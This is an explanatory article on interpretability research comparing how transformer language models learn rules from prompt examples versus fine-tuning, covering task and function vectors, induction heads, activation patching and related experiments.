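# Whether rules learned in context use the same internal machinery as trained-in behavior

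## What it would mean for two kinds of learning to share machinery

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It gains most of its abilities in pretraining, when an optimization algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts a huge body of text well. The model can then learn a new rule in two ways. A user can put examples of the rule in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The weights stay the same, and the model follows the rule only while the prompt is there. Or a developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on such examples, which changes the weights so that the model follows the rule in every later conversation.

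A rule learned in context and a trained-in behavior can produce identical outputs. Whether they also use the same internal machinery depends partly on what counts as "the same", so a concrete case helps.

### One prompt, step by step

Given the prompt "hot -> cold, tall -> short, big ->", a capable model continues with "small", although nothing in the prompt states the rule.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as a communication channel: each layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. They call it the residual stream. Every token position has one, with hundreds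 of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream just after the attention part has added its output. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) So the state at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts have written, which is why one can ask what a single part contributed.

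Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, then adds the weighted mix of their information to the stream at that position. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at one position without access to the others.

The model must produce its answer at the last arrow. The arrow itself carries no information about size or opposites, so attention heads must bring in at least two facts from earlier in the prompt: the word in question is "big", and the examples pair words with their opposites. Later layers combine these facts, and the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with "small" scoring highest.

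Some of the parts that could do this are known. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined 13 models of 70 million to 3 billion parameters and found that 11 had attention heads whose weights map a word to its opposite. The best such head in one model, Pythia-1b, got a little over 60% of 108 test words right. An Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used prompts that ask outright for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found separate internal features for the operation (antonym), the word operated on and the language. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time.

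The ability to form opposites is therefore in the weights before anyone writes a prompt, so the examples in the arrow prompt only have to select it.

### The same rule, trained in

Suppose a developer wants "big ->" on its own to produce "small". Without examples, the original model might instead continue with "bigger" or "large". The developer collects a few hundred pairs of words. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which for this pair is −log p("small" given "big ->"). It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Training a model to reproduce example answers in this way is called supervised fine-tuning. After enough rounds, the model produces "small" from "big ->" without any examples in the prompt.

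The prompt no longer contains examples for attention heads to read, so the changed weights must supply what the examples used to. They could do this in quite different ways that would still fit the training data. Training might install a permanent "give the opposite" signal at the arrow and leave the rest of the antonym machinery alone, or it might store the pairs one by one, without any general notion of opposites.

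Chat assistants usually go through a further stage, preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. One common method is DPO (direct preference optimization), which minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers to prompt x, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. The constant β controls how far the model can move from that copy.

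Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which can be used for either kind of training. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. LoRA therefore takes less memory, but it also limits the form the change can take, so a finding about LoRA may not hold for unrestricted fine-tuning.

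A fair comparison of the two kinds of learning requires the same starting model and the same examples, but *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons fine-tuned one model and prompted another of a different size.

### A rule that pretraining cannot have taught

Antonyms are a convenient example but in one respect a misleading one, because every model already knows them. Wei and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They took ordinary classification tasks, such as sorting sentences into negative and positive, and replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". A prompt might read "a dull, joyless film -> foo, a delight throughout -> bar", followed by a new sentence. The model can't know from pretraining which class is "foo", so it has to get the pairing from the prompt.

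The large models in the study lost little accuracy when foo and bar replaced the real labels, but the small ones lost a lot. A harder test swapped the real labels, so that praise was labeled "negative". OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the swapped labels, so its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly kept answering according to the ordinary meaning of the words. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) likewise reports that eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned swapped labels from a few examples.

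Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities. Task recognition means identifying from the examples a task that the model already knows. Task learning means acquiring a mapping it has never seen. In pure task recognition the pairing of inputs and labels is irrelevant:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model that only recognizes the task would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the examples. Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy stayed above chance and roughly flat, whatever the size of the model or the number of examples. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. With abstract labels such as numbers, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the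 largest GPT-3 model did as well as it had with the real labels. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the distinction between recognizing a task and learning one matters more here than the sizes at which task learning appeared.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning is also imprecise. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle abstract labels by mapping them onto concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. That seems plausible for the labels foo and bar, since the model can already tell praise from complaint and only needs to learn which label goes with which.

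Still, the two examples give different reasons to expect shared machinery. In-context learning and fine-tuning can both draw on the antonym mapping that pretraining put in the weights, so it would be surprising if they shared nothing. When a prompt pairs foo with bar, the pairing exists only in the activations while the prompt lasts, whereas fine-tuning has to write it into the weights. Evidence about antonyms therefore does not settle whether the two kinds of learning share machinery for foo and bar.

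### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose one model receives the full antonym prompt, and a fine-tuned version of it receives only "big ->". "They use the same machinery" could mean any of the following:

1. Same behavior: they give equal outputs on the same test words.
2. Same state: their activations are equal at some chosen place, such as the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer.
3. Same components: the same attention heads and MLPs produce the answer.
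4. Same algorithm: the same computation leads from input to output.

Two networks can behave identically and still have different internal states. For example, suppose two networks each multiply their input by 6 in two steps. One multiplies by 2 and then by 3, and the other by 3 and then by 2. Given 5, both output 30, but the intermediate value is 10 in the first and 15 in the second. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) worked this out analytically for two-layer linear networks and also found that networks with similar internal representations can compute different functions.

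The same state can, in turn, come from different components, because the residual stream is the sum of what the components add to it. In the prompted model, several heads that attend to the examples might each add part of a "give the opposite" signal at the arrow. In the fine-tuned model, a single early MLP might add the whole signal. Every later layer would then receive the same input in both models.

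Finally, the same components can run different algorithms. Suppose both models fail at the task when one particular MLP is removed. In the prompted model, this MLP combines "big" with a general antonym signal. In the fine-tuned model, training has turned it into a lookup table for the words in the training set. Testing a word outside that set would distinguish them. Given "ancient", the prompted model would still find "modern", but the fine-tuned model's lookup table would have no entry for it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained real networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, and found that small changes in settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data.

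Sharing one item on this list does not guarantee sharing the others, though. Small networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) all used variants of one algorithm but learned different sets of representations. Barez and colleagues note that an algorithm can persist during training while the components that carry it out change. Finding different heads therefore does not prove that the algorithm is different.

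### What the methods can prove

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what breaks. If the model no longer gives the antonym, the component was necessary on the prompts tested. It may still not carry the rule, because removing a component that handles word order or the arrow format would also break the answer. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because other components can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual head, in one study making up for about 70% of the loss.

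Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For the antonym rule, the source run could use the prompt above, and the destination run could use "hot -> hot, tall -> tall, wet ->", where the rule is to repeat the word. The experimenter copies the state at the final arrow in one layer of the source run into the same place in the destination run. If the output changes from "wet" to "dry", the copied state was enough to switch the rule. If it changes to "small", the state contained the source run's finished answer.

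The result of patching depends on the direction of copying. Restoring one part in a failing run has no effect if the answer needs two parts together, and breaking one part in a working run has no effect if another part would do. Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts, and it doesn't support conclusions about other kinds of prompt. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same once another head changes. When they tested this on a well-known circuit in the small model GPT-2, the effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. Assuming that the effect stays the same may therefore often be harmless, but researchers need to check it. According to Barez and colleagues, even a carefully identified set of components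 typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behavior, so in practice "the same components" means the same main ones.

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the activations h, giving h + αv. Researchers often compute v as the average activation on prompts that show a behavior minus the average on prompts that do not. A reliable change in output shows that this direction can influence the behavior, but not that the model normally uses it, since a large push may work through pathways that are otherwise idle. The Transformer Circuits Thread study, for example, had to apply synonym features at six times their natural strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku produce synonyms instead of antonyms.

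Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Of these tools, it is the easiest to compute and the easiest to over-interpret. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far from chance, but it means that only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Direction also doesn't reveal function. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the synonym and antonym features have opposite effects, but the vectors that detect them all have positive inner products with one another, so they are mildly similar by this measure.

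### Why safety training depends on the answer

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests largely by changing their weights through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The Transformer Circuits Thread study tentatively suggests that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, pretraining teaches many separate categories of harm, and fine-tuning then connects them to general "harmful request" features that trigger a refusal. After training, a prompt can still teach the model something new. When a model learns a behavior this way, does the behavior use the parts of the model that safety training changed, or bypass them?

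## Vectors that carry a rule from the prompt to the answer

Given "hot -> cold, tall -> short, big ->", a model could keep using the examples at every layer until it produces "small", or it could condense them partway through into one internal state that represents "give the opposite" and work from that state alone. Researchers can test this by copying the state into a run with no examples. If the model then gives antonyms, the state is enough to convey the rule. Two groups did this independently in 2023, and most later work builds on their procedures.

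### Moving one state into an empty prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two parts. For examples S and a query x, the output of the whole model T is

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

A turns the examples into a vector θ, and f applies that vector to the query. The equation makes two claims that could easily be false, since attention gives every layer access to the whole prompt: θ does not depend on the query, and f does not go back to the examples. The procedure enforces both:

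1. Write a prompt with the examples, followed by a dummy query such as "plum" and an arrow.
2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
3. Start a new run on the real query alone, "big ->".
4. After layer L, overwrite the state at the arrow with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

Hendel and colleagues tried different values of L and chose the best, which lay at a similar intermediate depth in all the LLaMA models they tested. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. With the bare query, they reached only 10 to 20%. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with the bare query, 74% with the vector and 80% with the examples.

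The vector also overrides examples that contradict it. The researchers gave a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, which it did correctly 96% of the time. When they overwrote the state at the arrow with the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced that form 95% of the time, even though the past-tense examples were still in the prompt. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the injected rule 77% and 78% of the time. So from layer L on, it relied mostly on the state at the arrow rather than on the examples. However, all these tasks have one-token answers, and the experiments do not show how the model builds or uses the vector.

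### Building the vector from a few heads

A task vector is a whole slice of the residual stream, so it holds whatever else the model has computed at that arrow. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that matters. They looked only at attention heads, because heads are what moves information from the examples to the arrow. Their procedure for a task t is:

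1. For each head h, average its output at the last position over many prompts with correct examples. Call this ā_h(t).
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples ("hot -> short, tall -> cold, big ->"), so that the prompt p̃ no longer shows the rule.
3. Run the model on p̃, replace the output of head h with ā_h(t), and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises:

effect(h) = P(y | p̃, a_h := ā_h(t)) − P(y | p̃)

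4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the set H of heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up their mean outputs:

v_t = Σ_(h∈H) ā_h(t)

The sum v_t is the function vector. H contains only 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The procedure measures what these heads can restore but doesn't test whether the model needs them.

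Todd and colleagues then added v_t to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model, with no examples in the prompt. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They scored only queries the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so these figures are shares of what the ten-example prompt achieves. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. When GPT-J completed the words 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

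The antonym vector must trigger a computation that later layers carry out, because adding a fixed vector cannot by itself turn each word into its antonym. If adding v to the representation of "big" gave the representation of "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, so 2v would equal 0 and v would do nothing. When Todd and colleagues added the vectors in late layers, the effect dropped sharply, as one would expect if too few layers remained to carry out the computation.

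The vector contains more than a list of likely answers. The antonym vector decoded to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general. A substitute vector that matched the top 100 decoded words reached only 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original.

Some function vectors combine by simple arithmetic. Take a list of countries and the task of naming the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it from three others:

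v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

In GPT-J this reached 60%, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But the same method reached only 7% on finding the antonym of the last word in a list, compared with 25% for examples. Choosing an item and transforming it seem to be separable only for some tasks.

### How the examples add up

These vectors are averages over many prompts, which hides how the examples in one prompt produce the vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector for each prompt separately. To get the contribution vᵢ of a single example, they blocked attention from the last position to all the other examples. They then fitted

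v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with one set of weights w for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, their main model, the fitted sum had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the true vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. When they injected the sum into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the true vector's accuracy.

The fit stayed good when the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another. We would expect this if each example on its own points to a task the model knows. Adding up the examples' separate contributions would not so easily produce a rule that emerges only from comparing several of them.

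The examples do not contribute equally, though. An example such as "cut -> cut" is ambiguous because it fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and measured how the function-vector heads divided their attention. In a past-tense task with ten examples, the clear ones received 32% of the attention when the examples could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could. On ordinary tasks without ambiguous examples, the heads mostly gave more attention to the last examples, and letting the examples attend to one another made the attention more even.

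An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, and attends more to positions where the two match more closely. A third vector, the "value", determines what the head copies from each position. Wang and colleagues let the examples influence one another through only the queries and keys, or only the values. Influence through the queries and keys improved the function vector more consistently, while influence through the values sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. So earlier examples help mainly by changing which examples the model draws on. That looks more like identifying a task than averaging over the evidence, although the experiments cover only simple mappings.

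### The same rule in another format

If a function vector represented only the rule, it would be the same whatever the prompt looked like. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation. They wrote each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

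Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. The direction of a function vector thus depends much more on the question format than on the rule.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do track the rule. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were on every pair of prompts, then ranked the heads by how well that similarity predicted whether the two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs a concept vector. In every model, at most four of the top 20 heads on this ranking were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

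One test prompt shows how function vectors and concept vectors differ. It gave examples of antonyms, then of French translations, and ended with "salty". Without either vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with one. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. On average, however, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors from a matching format, and almost no effect in prompts without examples. The heads that represent the rule most abstractly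 therefore differ from those that do most to make the model follow it.

This seems compatible with the 2023 results, because Todd and colleagues varied the format only by changing the prefixes and separators around the examples. Their vectors still reached 40% on average across 20 such templates. A function vector seems to work much better after this kind of change than after a change of language or question type.

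### Telling the model the rule

A user can also state a rule outright, as in "give the opposite of each word". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared stated rules with demonstrated ones on about 50 tasks. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for uninformative prompts they used random text sampled from the model, Wikipedia passages, and instructions for other tasks, all matched to the real instruction in probability. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure. In the best models, the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

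Instructions and examples led to mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for each had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, though chance would produce less than one. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, with heads selected using one kind of prompt and activations recorded under the other. In most cases, heads selected using instructions worked better with activations from examples than heads selected using examples did with activations from instructions. The researchers infer that models handle instructions partly with heads that play a minor role in learning from examples. Adding both vectors at once usually beat adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

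Instruction vectors worked better in models that had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. In three cases, a vector from such a model also worked well in that model's base version. Those base models could evidently already act on the vector, even if they were worse at producing it from an instruction.

Both studies matter for comparing prompting with training, because two prompts for the same rule, in one model with fixed weights, can lead to nearly perpendicular vectors and mostly different heads. If a prompted model and a fine-tuned model differ in these ways on the antonym task, the difference may have nothing to do with training. It is informative only if it is larger than the difference between one prompt and another, and if both models answer questions in the same format.

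### Rules that one vector fails to express

A task vector from ten examples might seem to contain ten examples' worth of information. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that it acts like a single example, blended from the original ones. They derive this in simplified transformers with linear attention, where the weights on earlier positions need not sum to one. In its simplest form, such a network estimates a matrix W from the examples and answers a query x with Wx. If the prompt contains only one example (x₁, y₁), the estimate is proportional to

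W = y₁x₁ᵀ

This matrix has rank one: whatever the input, the output is a multiple of y₁.

If a rank-one matrix W has to apply a rule in both directions, so that y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y must be multiples of the same vector. So y = cx for some number c, and x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, which makes c either 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore apply a two-way rule only by copying its input or negating it, and it cannot swap two arbitrary vectors.

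To see whether real models have the same limit, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses. One prompt read "a -> A, B -> b, c -> C, D ->", where the rule is to switch the case. A task vector in Llama 7B handled each direction well by itself, with 91% for upper case and 99% for lower case. The mixed versions went much worse:

| Two-way task | Ten examples in the prompt | Task vector only |
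|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Copying | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

In the case-switching task, the vector still led to the right letter, but the case was almost random. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions, and they fit the theory if a model represents opposites as x and −x.

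That last step is doubtful, because words such as "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors. Pretraining offers another explanation for the table. Models learn "give the opposite" there as a single skill that works in both directions, but "translate into whichever of the two languages this is not" is a much rarer request, so there may be no ready-made skill for a vector to select. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the cause is a limit on what one vector can hold or a gap in what the model already knows. Injecting a separate vector at every arrow helped only slightly, raising accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5% in Llama 13B with four examples in the prompt.

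Adding one fixed vector also misses part of what an instruction does. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images under two instructions, such as naming a story's topic and naming its emotion. They looked for the simplest map that turns the model's internal states x under the first instruction into those under the second. A fixed shift, x + b, moved the models' answers toward the second instruction. But only a map that also mixes the dimensions of x, xM + b, came close to reproducing how the second instruction groups the stimuli. A story's topic and emotion lie along different directions, so it makes sense that shifting every state by the same amount cannot make the relevant one more prominent.

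An extracted vector can also fail because the extraction was poor. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) skipped the examples and trained a vector θ directly. They froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to minimize

−log p(y | x, θ)

over queries x and correct answers y. They injected the vector at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged over seven datasets. The trained vectors reached 83.5%, while vectors extracted by either of the 2023 methods reached about 37%. Eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%. The comparison flatters the trained vectors somewhat, because extracted ones depend more on the choice of layer, but the trained ones were better at every layer.

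Training a vector is a very small case of fine-tuning. The vector had 4,096 numbers in a model of 8 billion parameters, yet it matched the prompt. Because the weights were frozen, the vector could only set off computations the model could already perform. Yang and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads above the injection point. Removing the 10% of these heads that mattered most reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%. So for tasks like these, a prompt and a training procedure can both work by placing a vector in the residual stream for existing components to act on. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change those components, but injection experiments don't test whether it does.

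### Selecting a skill or carrying a new rule

Most of this evidence fits the idea that the examples select a skill already stored in the weights. If so, the model applies an in-context rule such as antonyms almost entirely with trained-in machinery, which a fine-tuned model can also use. This explanation is much less certain for rules such as the foo and bar labels, where the vector would have to contain the mapping itself instead of selecting one from the weights.

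Function vectors work less well on tasks that depend more on the context. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared 17 datasets that test stored knowledge, such as capitals and antonyms, with 16 that require understanding a text in the prompt, such as detecting hate speech. They tested transformers, state-space models (which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of using attention) and hybrids of the two, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the outputs of the top heads to prompts without examples clearly helped most models on the stored-knowledge datasets. On the other datasets the gains were smaller and erratic, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B accuracy fell. In all but one model, the top heads for the two groups of tasks were also largely different.

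Mamba2, a state-space model, was the exception to the first pattern. The vectors barely helped it even on stored knowledge, although removing the same heads hurt it about as much as it hurt other models. A component can therefore matter for in-context learning without carrying a portable version of the rule.

All the models in that comparison could still learn new pairings. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels, for instance by marking hateful posts as "non-hate", accuracy on the swapped labels rose with the number of examples. This test measured only behavior, so it does not show whether a vector carried the new pairing. But function vectors contributed little on these datasets even with the usual labels, so the models probably rely heavily on another mechanism. One candidate the researchers mention is induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern.

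A task vector can carry at least some information that the model's weights don't already store. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on prompts that each used a freshly drawn linear function, y = w·x, with six numbers in w, so the weights could not have stored those numbers in advance. When the researchers inserted a task vector into a run without examples, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The vector must have carried information about w, though less than the examples did, since the model was more accurate with the examples in the prompt. In deeper networks the information seemed to spread over several layers, which made it harder to capture in any one vector.

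Even there, the networks had learned in training how to apply a linear function, and the prompt supplied only the numbers. The foo and bar labels may work similarly, with the prompt supplying only which label goes with praise and which with complaint. If so, a fine-tuned model could distinguish praise from complaint the same way the prompted model does but store the label pairing elsewhere.

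## Attention heads that look up and copy the rule

When a prompt pairs foo with bad reviews and bar with good ones, some part of the model has to retrieve that pairing each time it answers. Injecting a vector shows that one internal state is enough to produce an answer, but not which parts the model needs when the examples are in the prompt. Researchers look for those parts by removing attention heads or cutting the connections between them, and they now have a fairly detailed account of the foo and bar case.

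### Copying what came next

The first candidate was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer transformers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. Two heads together predict "Dursley":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then contains a record that "Mrs" came before.
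2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" finds the position with that record, attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this process down further into five operations, all of which have to work. The same circuit copies random tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases.

Literal copying can't solve either of the tasks so far, though. Given "a dull, joyless film -> foo, a delight throughout -> bar, a tedious mess ->", an induction head at the last arrow promotes both labels, because both followed an arrow. In the antonym prompt, "cold" and "short" followed the earlier arrows, and the right answer, "small", doesn't appear in the prompt.

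Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, nevertheless proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, if some of them match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context improves prediction. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, just as induction heads formed. (A difference of one nat in log-probability means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.) One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, showed neither change. But when the researchers mixed part of the previous token's key into each token's key, even one-layer models improved.

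Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations and a few suggestive examples. In one, they gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. A head like this could also solve the foo and bar task by attending to the labels of earlier sentences in the same class.

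### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Later experiments at first seemed to confirm the proposal. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing 1% of these heads substantially reduced performance on tasks with a few examples in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) showed that such experiments can mix up the effects of two kinds of head. They scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on how strongly it behaved as an induction head and how much it contributed to function vectors. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven models. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing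 many induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals, first taking out induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads, then doing the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing only function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The procedure somewhat favors function-vector heads because it selects them for their effect on correct answers, but the selection and the test used different tasks.

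On the loss measure from 2022, the ranking reversed in all but the smallest models, and induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads. This reversal explains much of the disagreement. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a model can lower its loss late in a text by copying them, without learning any task from examples.

In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

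*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need that intermediate step. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, so training did not reward copying. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. A control model also reached 94% when they ignored its loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

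Yet by the end of training it did about as well as the normal model (19.5% against 20.6%) on 34 tasks such as naming capitals, where the answer usually has to come from the weights. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples that had the same answer as the query, it scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed, and the tasks still depended on them. These accuracies are low, some weak induction heads remained, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind, but the result counts against the idea that models must go through a phase of strong copying first.

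For antonyms, the model may be copying meanings rather than tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. Llama 2 7B was given a list of ten words and had to continue a second list with their antonyms, synonyms or translations. Removing the meaning-copying heads hurt all three tasks but not literal copying, whereas removing the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left the other tasks intact. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. In the antonym prompt, meaning-copying heads might therefore supply the word "big", while function-vector heads supply the signal to reverse it.

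### Recognizing the labels and choosing one

Few-shot accuracy combines task recognition and task learning. In a classification task, task recognition means recognizing that the answer must be one of the labels, and task learning means choosing the right one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads for each.

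Their scores use the last step of the model's computation. Each token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u_t, and the token's logit is the inner product of u_t with the final state. For two labels, the vectors u_foo and u_bar span a plane. If a is a head's output at the last position and Pa is the part of it that lies in this plane, the scores are

recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = a · (u_correct − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

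A high recognition score means the head pushes strongly toward the labels in general, while a high learning score means its push within the plane favors the correct label.

In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still labels. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, and removing them had much the same effect. That makes sense, because copying whatever followed earlier arrows produces labels without choosing between them.

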